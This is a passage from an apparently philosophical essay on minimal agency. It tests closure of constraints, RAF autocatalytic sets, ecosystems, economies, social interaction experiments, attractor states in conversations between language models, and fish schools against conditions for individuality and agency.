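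Under the stricter definition that Mossio and Bich use, the flame produces at most one constraint and so doesn't have closure. They report that researchers disagree about whether it produces even one. Some hold that a flame constrains its own reactions, and others that external conditions are enough to explain what it does. The flame's three contributions are all effects of the same heat, not separate structures that rebuild one another, so they don't count as three constraints. The wick is a separate structure, but the flame burns it away rather than rebuilding it.

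Later work makes much the same distinction. According to *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024), candles, tornadoes and the water cycle have closure of processes but not necessarily closure of constraints. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes closure as the transition "from a flame to a cell".

### Applying closure to real systems

No biologist has a complete list of an organism's constraints, so any finding of closure is provisional. Montévil and Mossio also recognize that a yes-or-no answer is unhelpful when two organisms depend on each other. They suggest enlarging an imaginary volume and counting how many new dependencies each enlargement adds. The increase should be large inside a cell, fall sharply at its edge and rise again at the next cell. They expect a biofilm, a layer of bacteria living together, to score lower than a single bacterium,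 but they illustrate the procedure only with a toy example. The procedure seems better suited to systems whose parts are close together than to groups whose members are widely scattered.

Whether a human group passes Montévil and Mossio's test for closure can depend on how the group is described. In their example, some members hunt, others cook, and each side needs the other. They think the group probably lacks closure because cooking comes after hunting, which makes the dependence on hunting indirect. But if another member builds the cooks' hearths, cooking depends directly on building, and building and hunting both depend directly on cooking, so all three activities seem to meet the conditions. It would be odd if adding a hearth-builder turned a loose group into an individual. Montévil and Mossio admit that such cases need a finer description, and until there is one, their test is less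 reliable for groups than for cells.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) describes how an experimenter might test for self-maintenance. The experimenter first separates the constraints from faster processes, then draws a graph of what produces, maintains, repairs or modulates what, and finally disturbs the candidate constraints one by one. Comparable disturbances elsewhere serve as controls, since damage to almost any part of a cell may harm the rest. The resulting profile records whether the candidate makes a causal difference, whether the system regenerates it, how far it depends on outside support, and how robust the finding is. Such a profile doesn't provide the clear-cut boundary that Montévil and Mossio hoped for in principle, but it is a more realistic goal.

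*A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) points out that closure, as defined by Rosen and by Montévil and Mossio, is a fixed-point condition. Roughly, the functional parts together regenerate the same set of functional parts. The paper adds that a living thing's range of possible states changes over its history. Montévil and Mossio's account partly allows for this, because an organism may gain and lose functions as long as the functions it has at any time form a closed set.

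### From Kauffman's idea to RAF sets

Kauffman proposed in 1971 that life might have begun with a set of molecules that catalyse one another's formation. No molecule would need to copy itself, because the set would reproduce as a whole. He argued that such sets would appear in any sufficiently complex mixture of catalytic polymers, which are chain molecules such as proteins. Mike Steel formalized the idea in 2000. In 2004 he and Wim Hordijk published an algorithm for finding these sets, which they called RAF sets, for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated".

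*A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm* (Hordijk, 2023) defines a chemical reaction system as a set X of molecule types, a set R of reactions, a list C of which molecules catalyse which reactions, and a food set F of molecules that the environment supplies. The "closure" of the food set is the food and everything that the reactions can build from it step by step, with or without catalysts. This sense of "closure" is unrelated to closure of constraints.

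A set of reactions is a RAF set if two conditions hold for every reaction in it:

- At least one of its catalysts is in the closure of the food set.
- All its ingredients are in the closure of the food set.

The closure here is computed using only the reactions in the set. The algorithm starts with all the reactions. It repeatedly computes the closure of the food set under the remaining reactions, then deletes every reaction that lacks an ingredient or has no catalyst in that closure. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining reactions are the largest RAF set in the system. If none remain, the system contains no RAF set. The running time is polynomial in the size of the network, so the method works on networks much too large to check by eye.

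Here is a network of six reactions with two food molecules, a and b.

| Reaction | Catalyst | Result |
|---|---|---|
| r1: a + b → c | d | Stays |
| r2: b + b → d | c | Stays |
| r3: a + c → e | d | Stays |
| r4: d + g → h | c | Deleted in round 3 |
| r5: b + e → g | k | Deleted in round 2 |
| r6: a + a → k | None | Deleted in round 1 |

In round 1, the six reactions can build c, d, e, g, h and k from a and b, so every ingredient is available. Only r6 has no catalyst, so the algorithm deletes it.

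**Round 2.** Without r6, nothing makes k, which is the only catalyst for r5. The algorithm deletes r5.

**Round 3.** Without r5, nothing makes g, which is an ingredient of r4. The algorithm deletes r4.

In round 4, the closure is a, b, c, d and e. The three remaining reactions, r1, r2 and r3, each have all their ingredients and a catalyst, so the algorithm stops. These reactions form the largest RAF set.

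This set contains a smaller RAF set, r1 and r2, which is irreducible because neither reaction can remain in a RAF set without the other. Since r1 needs d as its catalyst and r2 needs c, one of them has to happen without a catalyst before the set can get started. That is possible because a catalyst mainly speeds up a reaction that could occur anyway, but it may take a long time. A RAF set can therefore be present in the diagram of a network before it is active in the mixture.

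### How easily do RAF sets appear?

Critics of Kauffman's early model objected that it needed too much catalysis. The average number of reactions that each molecule catalysed had to increase exponentially with the length of the longest molecules in the model, which is chemically unrealistic. Hordijk and Steel found in simulations that a linear increase was enough, and a mathematical proof confirmed it.

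*Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel, 2011) measured more closely how much catalysis is needed for a RAF set to appear. The molecules in its model are strings of 0s and 1s that can join together or split, and each molecule has the same probability of catalysing any given reaction. With strings of up to 20 digits, which makes about two million molecule types, a RAF set appeared about half the time when each molecule catalysed about 1.5 reactions on average. The theoretical analysis had given a figure of 32.7. Part of the gap arose because the theory dealt with RAF sets that involve every type of molecule, but it overestimated the requirement for those sets too.

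They also fixed the probability of catalysis at one in a million and varied the maximum string length. No RAF sets appeared with strings of up to 15 digits. At 16 digits, about 94 per cent of the simulated systems had one, and from 17 on all of them did. Kauffman had expected such an abrupt change. One in a million is roughly the chance that a random peptide, a short protein-like chain, binds to an arbitrary target in laboratory screening. Binding is easier than catalysis, so the true probability of catalysis may be lower, in which case the mixture would have to be more diverse.

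RAF sets have been found in real chemistry as well as in strings of digits. *Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (Steel and Hordijk, 2018) cites examples in the metabolic network of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and in simple systems of RNA molecules that other researchers made in the laboratory. *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* adds that researchers have applied the algorithms to laboratory networks of peptides. These findings don't show that RAF sets arose spontaneously before there was life, since *E. coli* is the product of a long evolution and chemists prepared the laboratory systems.

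### What the RAF test leaves out

The formal definition of a RAF set doesn't require a boundary or anything else to keep the molecules together, and *Autocatalytic sets and boundaries* treats boundaries as a separate question. The largest RAF set doesn't identify an individual either, because it is the union of all the RAF sets in the system, as *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (2013) explains. If a list of reactions covered two unconnected ponds, each with its own RAF set, the algorithm would return both as one set. An irreducible RAF set is a better candidate for an individual because it can't consist of two independent RAF sets, though it may omit parts that are useful but not essential.

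The definition also allows a RAF set to include reactions that the rest of the set doesn't need. In the six-reaction network, r3 depends on the other reactions, but nothing else in the set uses its product, e. So e would fail condition 2 of closure of constraints.

A RAF set need not make any of its own catalysts. Hordijk and colleagues changed the definition in 2011 to allow catalysts that come straight from the food set. They had in mind an early form of the citric acid cycle, a central part of metabolism, that might have run on minerals or other simple catalysts from the environment. Such a network is worth studying, but its catalysts could be as external to it as the slope of the ground is to the water cycle. Hordijk and colleagues point out that adding a further condition to the definition would exclude these cases.

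The basic definition of a RAF set also leaves out decay and regulation. If c and d never broke down, r1 and r2 would still form a RAF set, even though the molecules already there would persist if the reactions stopped. Steel and Hordijk have since added reaction rates to the theory, but the basic definition concerns only which reactions are possible and what catalyses them. It doesn't require a network to detect that it is failing or to alter its exchanges with its surroundings. Hordijk and colleagues regard RAF sets as a minimal condition for the origin of life, necessary but not sufficient, and they mention inhibition and harmful side reactions among the things left out.

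The RAF test is too strict in one respect. Barandiaran's protocell fails it because its reactions have no listed catalysts and because the three chemicals in its ring can't be made from food alone; at least one of them must already be present. A cell that inherits its first ingredients from a parent could therefore maintain itself without being a RAF set.

The two tests overlap. In the six-reaction network, c and d each speed up the other's production without being changed by it. If both decay, and the uncatalysed reactions are too slow to replace them, c and d form a closed set of two constraints. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) states that all collectively autocatalytic systems of molecules have closure of constraints. That claim is plausible for systems that make their own catalysts, but it can't be true of every RAF set under the 2011 definition.

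In 2014, Mossio and Bich knew of no clear example of closure in non-living chemistry apart from abstract models such as autocatalytic sets, and they expected any real example to be at the edge of life. The laboratory networks may provide one if their catalysts decay and regenerate one another. A RAF analysis alone wouldn't show whether they do.

Closure of constraints is the better test of individuality because it requires members to contribute as well as benefit, and it takes into account how long things last. But passing this test is not enough for agency either, since a closed set of constraints need not regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

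### Ecosystems

In 2014, Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani extended closure of constraints to ecosystems, using the community living in a bromeliad, a tropical plant, as their case study. They define an ecological function as the effect an item of biodiversity has by constraining the flow of matter and energy, within a closed set of such constraints. In *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems* (2016), Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues illustrate this with a minimal ecosystem. Plants take carbon from the air, animals eat the plants, and decomposers break down the remains of both into nutrients that plants can use.

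"Constraint" can keep its precise meaning here if it refers to populations. A population of plants may stay much the same for years while carbon atoms pass through it, as a heart's structure does while blood passes through. An individual leaf isn't a constraint on the flow of carbon to a caterpillar, because the caterpillar eats it.

It is harder to show that these constraints depend on one another in the required sense. Animals leave carcasses for decomposers, and decomposers leave nutrients for plants, but carcasses and nutrients are materials rather than constraints. Montévil and Mossio distinguish a chain of processes, in which each process acts on the product of the last, from dependence between constraints, in which one constraint channels the production of another. If only the flow of carbon connects plants, animals and decomposers, the minimal ecosystem is more like the water cycle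 than like a heart. Ecologists would have to show that these groups also channel one another's growth. Mossio and Bich do not object in principle to ascribing closure to ecosystems, but say that doing so would need justification.

Pollination is a more promising case, since a bee carries pollen without using it up. Nunes-Neto and colleagues describe apple production near a national park in Bahia, Brazil. The trees' flowers support wild bees, the bees make fruit possible, and soil organisms break down fruit and other organic matter into nutrients for the trees. But cultivated apple trees can't reproduce without people, so the trees, bees and soil organisms don't form a closed set by themselves. Nunes-Neto and colleagues add two levels of social norms, which they call regulatory constraints. At one level, people apply norms to the ecosystem, such as how much the bees should pollinate. At the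 other, norms apply to people's own conduct, including public banks' policies for funding agriculture.

A bank's lending rules can meet the definition of a constraint, because they influence what farmers plant and remain in force after each loan. A farmer's expectation about pollination is different, because when bees fall short of it, the farmer has a poor harvest but the bees may be doing well by any standard of their own. Nunes-Neto and colleagues separate social norms from natural ones for this kind of reason, and they warn that imposing social norms too strongly can destroy an ecosystem's ability to maintain itself. Their account of the orchard is conceptual, and they don't report disturbing parts of the orchard to see which others deteriorate.

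Introduced species might provide such a test. Sfara and El-Hani argue that some of them fail to join an ecosystem's closure and so threaten its self-maintenance. If closure is real, researchers should be able to distinguish these species from those that do join, and to predict which introduced species will do damage.

Philosophers still disagree about whether theories of ecological function, including this one, apply the word "function" too liberally. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) rejects that way of judging them and proposes that a description of functions is adequate if it improves our understanding of the phenomenon. That standard is reasonable for ecologists, but it wouldn't settle whether an ecosystem is an individual, because a description can improve our understanding even when its author has drawn the ecosystem's boundary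 for convenience.

### Economies

The step from chemistry to economics relies on an analogy between reactions and production. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), Kauffman gives the example of a person using a hammer to nail two boards together. The boards and nail are like ingredients, and the hammer is like a catalyst that the economy also produces. He therefore calls the economy a "generalized" autocatalytic set that takes renewable resources and human labour as inputs. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012) adds conveyor belts and factory machines as examples of things that act like catalysts.

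In *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, Hordijk and Kauffman (2022) used a simulation to explore the analogy. In their model, new goods arise by combining existing ones. They treated the ways of producing goods as reactions and looked for RAF sets, which the resulting networks had a high probability of containing. They conclude that this strongly supports seeing the economy as an autocatalytic set. Because the networks came from a model and not from data on industries, the result is better evidence that an economy could contain such sets than that any actual economy does.

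The analogy between tools and catalysts is exact enough to check. A hammer changes how boards and nails become a joined object and is practically unchanged by the job, so it meets both of Montévil and Mossio's conditions over the time the job takes. Over years, it wears out and needs replacing. The main difference from chemistry is that boards and nails never join on their own. A chemical RAF set can start with a slow uncatalysed reaction, but a loop of tools that make one another has to start with cruder tools or bare hands.

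Kauffman himself warns that "catalysis" is a loose name for production functions or markets. A production function relates inputs to outputs, so it describes the whole process, whereas a catalyst is something the process leaves unchanged. A market might qualify if one specified which part of it was the constraint. For example, the rules of an exchange can stay the same through a day's trading, but the prices usually change. Without such details, "catalyst" means little more than "something that helps", and nobody can check condition II.

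The choice of food set matters even more. Kauffman counts human labour as part of what feeds the economy, so a RAF model would place it in the environment, along with sunlight and ore. The model can then show that goods help to produce other goods, but not that the economy maintains the people who do the work. If a modeller moved the workers into the network, their food, housing and training would become products of the network, and the algorithm might find a different RAF set. For a bacterium in sugar water, the chemistry largely determines what counts as food, but an economist has to decide before running the algorithm whether a carpenter is an ingredient, a catalyst or part of the environment.

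## Can an interaction sustain itself?

A meeting between two people is much smaller than an economy, and a camera can record most of what passes between them. *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) argues that such a meeting can itself become autonomous in the enactive sense, if only for a few minutes. If this is right, even a group of two can maintain itself in a way that neither member brings about alone.

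### Coordination

De Jaegher and Di Paolo start from coordination, which they define as a non-accidental correlation between the behaviour of two or more systems. The systems may be influencing each other now, may have done so in the past, or may all be responding to something else. Coordination takes little intelligence. Pendulum clocks on the same wall synchronize because each shakes the wall slightly. People often can't avoid coordinating. Schmidt and O'Brien asked pairs of people to swing pendulums with their arms without synchronizing. The swings were independent while the two looked elsewhere, but tended strongly to synchronize when they could see each other.

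In absolute coordination, two rhythms match perfectly, as when certain tropical birds sing duets in exact alternation. Relative coordination is looser. An adult and a child walking together have different natural strides, so the adult slows down now and then, the child skips a step, and they stay together without ever quite matching. De Jaegher, Peräkylä and Stevanovic (2016) point out in *The co-creation of meaningful action* that conversation usually works like this too. The next speaker starts within a short window around the end of the last turn, not at a fixed moment.

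De Jaegher and Di Paolo define a social interaction as a coupling between at least two autonomous agents who regulate the coupling itself, so that it becomes an autonomous organization without destroying their own autonomy. In their account, coordination must affect whether and how the encounter continues, and the encounter must affect which kinds of coordination are likely. Two clocks on a wall are coordinated, but they don't interact socially because they don't meet these conditions.

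People at a crowded bus stop warm one another, but this isn't a social interaction because nobody regulates the exchange of heat. Bumping into a stranger isn't one either, until somebody responds. Participants must also stay autonomous, so it isn't a social interaction if one person completely controls the other. In a couple dance, the follower agrees to be led but still contributes. If the follower went limp and the leader had to carry them, the dance would no longer be a social interaction.

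### Two people in a corridor

Two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor both step to the same side to let the other pass. They both correct at the same moment and are face to face again. De Jaegher and Di Paolo chose this example because the encounter continues even though both people want it to end. On their account, the mirrored steps preserve the symmetry between the two people, and this symmetry, together with the walls, makes another mirrored step more likely. The loop breaks when one person does something other than sidestep, such as inviting the other to go first.

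They offer this as an illustration and report no measurements. If both people tossed a coin to decide whether to step aside, they would block each other again half the time, so a couple of repeats could be chance. To show that the symmetry matters, somebody would have to film many such encounters and find that people block each other again more than half the time.

If they do, the mirrored steps and the symmetry depend on each other, and both disappear when either stops, which is roughly what clause 1.1 of the agency definition requires. But like the candle flame, the encounter renews at most one constraint, which is too few for closure of constraints. The symmetry may count as one because it channels the next steps and survives them. The walls also channel the steps, but they don't depend on the encounter.

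A conversation has more structure. De Jaegher and colleagues draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied face-to-face encounters as a domain with its own rules. A question puts pressure on the other person to answer, and it counts as a question partly because someone answers it. Speakers also have practices for repairing the misunderstandings that threaten every conversation. Even ending a call takes effort, and callers usually exchange an "okay" or two, good wishes and goodbyes before they hang up. These practices support one another, but they exist before any one conversation and outlast it. A single conversation therefore relies on them without doing much to maintain them. A community's whole practice of conversation would be a better candidate for closure than one phone call.

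De Jaegher and Di Paolo use the term "participatory sense-making" for interactions that coordinate how people make sense of things and produce meanings that none of them would have reached alone. One of their examples is a conversation over a video link with a short delay. A speaker called a presentation "pretty good", heard no immediate reply, and added "If you're into that kind of work." The listener, who may have liked the presentation too, then answered in the same cooler tone, though neither had intended to be lukewarm. A footnote in *Participatory sense-making* extends the idea to other animals, such as wolves, which circle each other in ways that can affect whether they fight.

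### Finding a partner by touch

Babies are sensitive to whether a partner is responding to them. In 1985, Murray and Trevarthen had mothers and babies interact over a video link, then replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording from earlier in the same session. The mother's face was as expressive as before, but her behaviour was no longer connected to the baby's, and the babies became upset.

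In 2009, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart published an experiment that tested a minimal version of this situation. Two people each moved an "avatar" along an invisible line and felt a touch signal whenever it overlapped something. Each could meet a fixed object, the partner's avatar, or a "shadow" that copied the partner's movements at a fixed distance. All three felt the same, but the partner felt nothing when the shadow was touched, and so could respond only to contact with the avatar. Participants had to click whenever they thought they had found the other person.

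Most clicks were on target, but a participant who had just touched the partner's avatar was not significantly more likely to click than one who had just touched the shadow. Individually, participants didn't seem able to tell the two apart. They succeeded because both were searching. If their avatars cross, both people feel it and turn back, so they meet again. If one person touches the other's shadow, only that person turns back, while the other moves on and so does the shadow. Contact with the live partner is therefore more stable, so more of the clicks happen there.

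Critics objected that this required little mental ability from the participants. A device that clicked at random would have done about as well, since the pair spent most of their contact time touching each other anyway.

Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, changed the instructions to meet this objection. They told 17 pairs of people that each pair was a team in a tournament and should help each other. Each pair played 15 rounds of one minute, with one click per player per round and no feedback. The median player's clicks were 92 per cent accurate.

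| What the player touched | Contacts | Clicks | Clicks per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's avatar | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17 |
| Partner's shadow | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65 |
| Fixed object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20 |

Random clicking would have produced about the same rate in every row, so these players could to some extent tell a live partner from a copy. Players clicked on the avatar about ten times as often as on the shadow, but mostly because the stability of mutual contact led them to touch it nearly six times as often.

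Teammates also tended to succeed together. Both clicked correctly in 131 of the 255 rounds, and only one did in 76. Overall, players clicked correctly about two thirds of the time. If teammates had succeeded independently at that rate, both would have been right in about 112 rounds and only one in about 114. Differences in skill between teams could explain some of this gap. They probably don't explain why, when both players were right, their clicks were most often less than two seconds apart, even though neither could sense the other's click.

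Players had taken turns more before they both clicked correctly, with one moving while the other kept still and then the reverse. A shadow can't take turns, because it can't detect that someone is waiting for it. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, turn-taking averaged 0.23 before joint successes, 0.14 before correct clicks by one player alone and 0.11 before wrong clicks. Even the successful pairs were far from perfect alternation, so this was relative coordination at best.

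After each round, players who had clicked rated how clearly they had experienced their partner, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (clear experience). Ratings averaged 3.11 when both players clicked correctly, 2.75 when only one did, and 2.89 for wrong clicks, so players who were right alone reported no clearer experience than players who were wrong. One player clicked correctly 11 times out of 11 but reported no experience of the partner, which suggests that people can do the task well without feeling their partner's presence.

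Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, repeated the experiment with ten new pairs and 20 rounds, using a better statistical model that accounted for each player giving many ratings. These players were less accurate, with 72 per cent of clicks correct, but clearer experience was again associated with mutual recognition, not with accuracy alone. Players reported a clear experience for 44 per cent of correct clicks in rounds where both succeeded, 20 per cent of other correct clicks and 16 per cent of wrong ones. Hermans and colleagues had found the same link in a shorter version of the experiment with adolescents.

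The 2020 study also tested a bolder idea, that two people might share a single experience instead of having one each. If so, their experience might be clearer when they click within three seconds of each other. The researchers found no clear direct effect of this kind and describe their evidence for a shared experience as indirect.

*Dancing together in virtual space* (Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) examines what this is like for the participants. The team asked 54 people to write about their experience after each of the last six of 14 rounds, and sorted the answers into 62 categories. Participants wrote of searching and of being found, of nudging the other person and waiting for a reply. One compared it to a blind dance, "like leading and being led at the same time". Descriptions of both partners being active and receptive were more frequent than in the team's earlier studies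 of more natural encounters. The reports fit the turn-taking that other researchers measured. But people wrote them after the event, and the team left the movement data for later analysis, so we don't yet know whether the people who felt they were dancing were better coordinated.

### Two robots with one neuron each

A simulation shows more simply how an interaction can change what goes on inside the participants. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) describes a 2013 model of two robots, each with a single artificial neuron. The neuron's state is one number, and in isolation, whether that number rises or falls depends only on its present value. It can't rise through a value and later fall back through it, so it can't oscillate. A continuous system needs at least two dimensions to oscillate and three to behave chaotically, but the neurons did both while the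 robots interacted.

Stapleton and Froese conclude that the two "brains", their bodies and the environment between them formed one system, and that nobody could explain either neuron's activity from that neuron alone. This is mathematically correct, but the effect doesn't require a partner. A neuron that received a signal from the tides would oscillate too, and no one would say that the robot and the sea had become an individual. The model shows that coupling can make activity richer, but it doesn't show whether the coupling sustains itself.

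### Cause or component?

Froese and colleagues used their 2014 experiment to argue for a stronger conclusion, that interaction can partly *constitute* social understanding. On this view, interaction is part of how one person perceives another and doesn't merely make the perception possible. Eye movements, for example, are part of reading, while a lamp only makes it possible.

These results are compatible with the view that understanding happens entirely in the brain. A responsive partner produces a different pattern of touches from a shadow, and each player's brain could use that pattern as evidence. Both players would then tend to succeed, and to feel sure of each other, in the rounds where the evidence was good. An earlier variation by Lenay and Stewart had a similar weakness. They gave each object its own sound, and participants could then identify the partner, but they could have done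 so just by noticing which moving sound they heard most often. The 2014 design removed the sounds, so recognition had to come from the interaction. The interaction was therefore necessary for this task, but it could still be only a cause of recognition.

An experiment could pair players with a computer that takes turns as people do. If players reported feeling its presence as clearly as a human partner's, a responsive exchange would be enough to produce the feeling, and there would be less reason to suppose that two people share one experience.

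Another objection, from the philosopher Glenda Satne, is that participatory sense-making doesn't distinguish persons from simple organisms or artificial systems. She argues that social understanding also requires participants to keep track of each other's goals. But De Jaegher and Di Paolo claim only that interaction is one element of social understanding, so they can agree that individuals must contribute something too. They also deliberately left open what kinds of participants can take part, as the example of the wolves shows.

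The philosopher Helen Longino has argued that interactions deserve investigation in their own right, alongside individuals and groups. Researchers on minimal agency can study what happens between a group's members without first settling what one person's understanding consists of or whether the group is an agent. They can ask how an interaction widens or narrows what each participant can do, and they can alter the interaction itself, for instance by adding a delay. Physicists already study self-propelled oil droplets this way, without needing to regard the bands that droplets form as agents. Thutupalli and colleagues found that these bands soon scattered when the droplets were between two close walls, but lasted when the walls were farther apart.

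Kronsted, Henley and Giguere (2026) do credit the group with a mind of sorts. In *Making sense together*, they use participatory sense-making to describe students who create a dance as a single cognitive system, which changes as its members switch between leading, following, objecting and observing. They base this on their experience as dance teachers and propose studies to test it. Their observation that students behave differently in different groups is convincing, but the more cautious approach explains it equally well.

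### Self-sustaining, but for whose sake?

Even if an interaction sustains itself, that satisfies only the individuality condition. Agency also requires interactional asymmetry, which the two people in the corridor lack because, as a pair, they do nothing to alter their coupling with their surroundings. If a third person pushes between them, the encounter ends, and nothing in its organization counteracts the disruption.

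Norms are harder to rule out. The encounter has viability conditions in the thinnest sense, since it lasts only while the corridor is narrow and the steps mirror each other. But it has no way to detect and correct a loss of symmetry, and both people would be glad if the symmetry failed. If ending the encounter is a success for both of them, we would need a separate reason to call it a failure for the encounter, and the corridor example provides none.

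Repair in conversation is closer to adaptivity. Someone notices a misunderstanding and says "no, I meant Tuesday", usually before the conversation breaks down. The simplest explanation is that speakers do this for their own purposes, such as meeting on the right day or not seeming rude. Evidence that the conversation has a norm of its own would have to come from repairs that keep it going but can't be explained by either speaker's purposes or by manners both have learned.

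Stapleton and Froese reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They think the perceptual crossing experiments show that two people can share a "second-person" perspective, in which each is aware of the other's awareness of them, but they don't think the pair acquires its own point of view, because each participant keeps an individual one throughout. They also accept that a group's dynamics could meet the definition of autonomy without making the group an agent.

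### Two language models in conversation

When two copies of a language model talk with no task and no human taking part, the conversation often drifts in a predictable direction. Anthropic described this in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports on the model's testing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes the finding as follows. More than 90 per cent of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, and their vocabulary shrank to very little. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state, or set of states, in which a system tends to settle from many starting points.

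The pattern also appears in models other than Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between copies of the same model, and several of the models reached the same state. With a finished dialogue in their context, models also gave different answers to surveys about what the world is like and responded more safely to harmful requests.

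Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in a more ordinary setting, by having models debate 20 controversial topics, such as social policies, for 20 turns. They converted each message into 384 numbers representing its content and style, to measure how far apart two messages were. When copies of the same model debated each other, the conversations began in much the same region whichever model was used, but each model's conversations then moved towards a different area. This also happened when the researchers replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with neutral ones. Repeated runs ended in similar places.

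One of their measures is weaker than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final messages. They treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation, but the average squared distance between two sets of points always includes the spread of both sets, so the score can't fall below 1. Two equally spread sets that overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

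When different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each talked to its own copy. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano moved 68 per cent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart. The two models in a pair often shifted by different amounts. Claude Haiku moved about 27 per cent of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, and GPT-4.1 nano about 67 per cent. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too.

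This has some of the features that De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe. Each message affects the next, both partners change, and the result differs from what either would have produced with a different partner. It is less clear that the conversation sustains itself. In the corridor, whether the encounter continues depends on what the two people do. In these experiments, a program passes messages between the models for a number of turns that the researchers chose. Even if the models said goodbye at turn 10, the program would still prompt them for turn 11.

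A pattern *within* the conversation is a better candidate. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that each copy of Claude replies slightly more positively than its partner did, so a small bias grows over many turns. Gratitude would then produce more gratitude, just as mirrored steps produce more mirrored steps. But a language model can get into a loop without a partner. Ko and Geiping cite work by Wang and colleagues in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions.

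The shadow in the perceptual crossing experiments suggests a way to test whether the partner has to be responsive. Researchers could replace one model's live messages with messages recorded from another conversation. If the other model still reached the same state, the pattern wouldn't depend on a responsive partner. Ko and Geiping's debates between different models show that it matters which model the partner is, but not whether the partner has to respond, since recorded messages from Claude Haiku might have much the same effect as live ones.

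As in the corridor, the other two conditions for agency, interactional asymmetry and normativity, are not met. Claude Haiku and its partners pull on each other unequally, but the condition requires an asymmetry between the pair and its surroundings. An attractor is no more a norm than a planet's orbit is, so a conversation that stays away from the spiritual bliss attractor has not failed.

A more basic difficulty is that De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition requires at least two autonomous agents. In 2010, they and the philosopher Shaun Gallagher said it could cover interactions with robots, but only if the robots are autonomous in the enactive sense. If language models aren't autonomous in this sense, two of them can't have a social interaction by this definition, however much they influence each other. A person talking to a model would also be more like the dancer with the doll than like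 someone talking to a friend, although, unlike the doll, the model answers.

One could drop the requirement that the parts be autonomous, keep the rest, and ask whether a coupling between them can itself become autonomous. This is a coherent possibility, since a cell is autonomous and the chemical reactions in it aren't. Stapleton and Froese call an agent built from such parts a "multi-system agent", and reserve "collective agency" for groups whose members are also agents. But the reactions in a cell keep one another going, whereas two models in conversation supply each other with text, and the program and computers that run the exchange keep running regardless of what the models write.

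## Are swarms and insect colonies agents?

Some larger groups of animals seem to protect themselves, unlike two people meeting in a corridor, who do nothing as a pair to protect their encounter from interruption. Fish crowd together when they smell danger, and honeybees keep their developing young at a nearly constant temperature. Stapleton and Froese apply the three conditions for agency to such groups.

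Stapleton and Froese sort groups by whether the members are agents, the whole is an agent, or both. In a multi-agent system, the members are agents but the whole is not. (Engineers also call groups of programs multi-agent systems, but Stapleton and Froese count neither the programs nor the group as agents.) In a multi-system agent, the whole is an agent but its members are not. They count only a multi-agent agent, an agent made of agents, as collective agency.

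| Group | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Are the members agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock or fish school | Open question | Probably | No | Yes |
| Colony of ants, bees or termites | Probably, but only through behaviour | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Multicellular body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

### Flocks and their three rules

In 1987, Craig Reynolds produced realistic flocking in a computer simulation with three rules. Each simulated bird avoided collisions, matched its neighbours' velocity and stayed close to the rest of the flock. Stapleton and Froese presume that real flocks work in much the same way.

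A flock has no membrane and doesn't produce its birds, but their interactions hold it together, so it is a real pattern and not just a convenient grouping. Stapleton and Froese leave open whether that is enough for individuality. They think a flock probably meets the asymmetry condition, since it moves itself instead of being pushed by its surroundings.

They reject flocks on the normativity condition. A flock exists if and only if all the birds follow the three rules, so it can't be doing badly but still able to recover, as a hungry bacterium can. It also can't adapt, because that would mean changing its internal dynamics, which consist entirely of the three rules, and changing the rules would end the flock.

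This argument doesn't account for the settings in each rule, such as how close is too close and how strongly a bird responds to its neighbours. These settings can change without removing the rule. A flock might therefore become tighter or looser and still exist, as experiments show that schools of fish do.

In *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups*, Sosna, Twomey and colleagues filmed groups of 40 golden shiners, a small schooling fish, in a shallow tank. After an hour, an automatic sprayer released either water or Schreckstoff, a substance that escapes from the skin of injured fish and frightens others. When the fish were first exposed to Schreckstoff, the typical distance between nearest neighbours fell by about 2 cm. The fish also startled more often, and each startle spread to about one more fish on average.

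The spread seems to have increased because the fish were closer together, rather than because each fish had become more responsive to its neighbours' startles. Sosna and colleagues found no clear change in how a fish responded to a startle at a given distance and visual angle. In their model of how startles spread, the change in spacing was enough to produce the larger waves, and a change in responsiveness alone was not. By the third exposure, the fish still startled more often than before the spray, but they no longer moved closer together, and the waves were no larger than usual. The school's sensitivity to alarm thus depended on its arrangement, which could change within minutes.

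Other fish seem to change the rules by which they interact. *Collective order and group structure of shoaling fish* describes an experiment by Schaerf and colleagues on groups of eight X-ray tetras. When given an alarm cue, the fish remained a group throughout but swam more slowly, closer together and less well aligned. There was evidence that they were also applying different rules.

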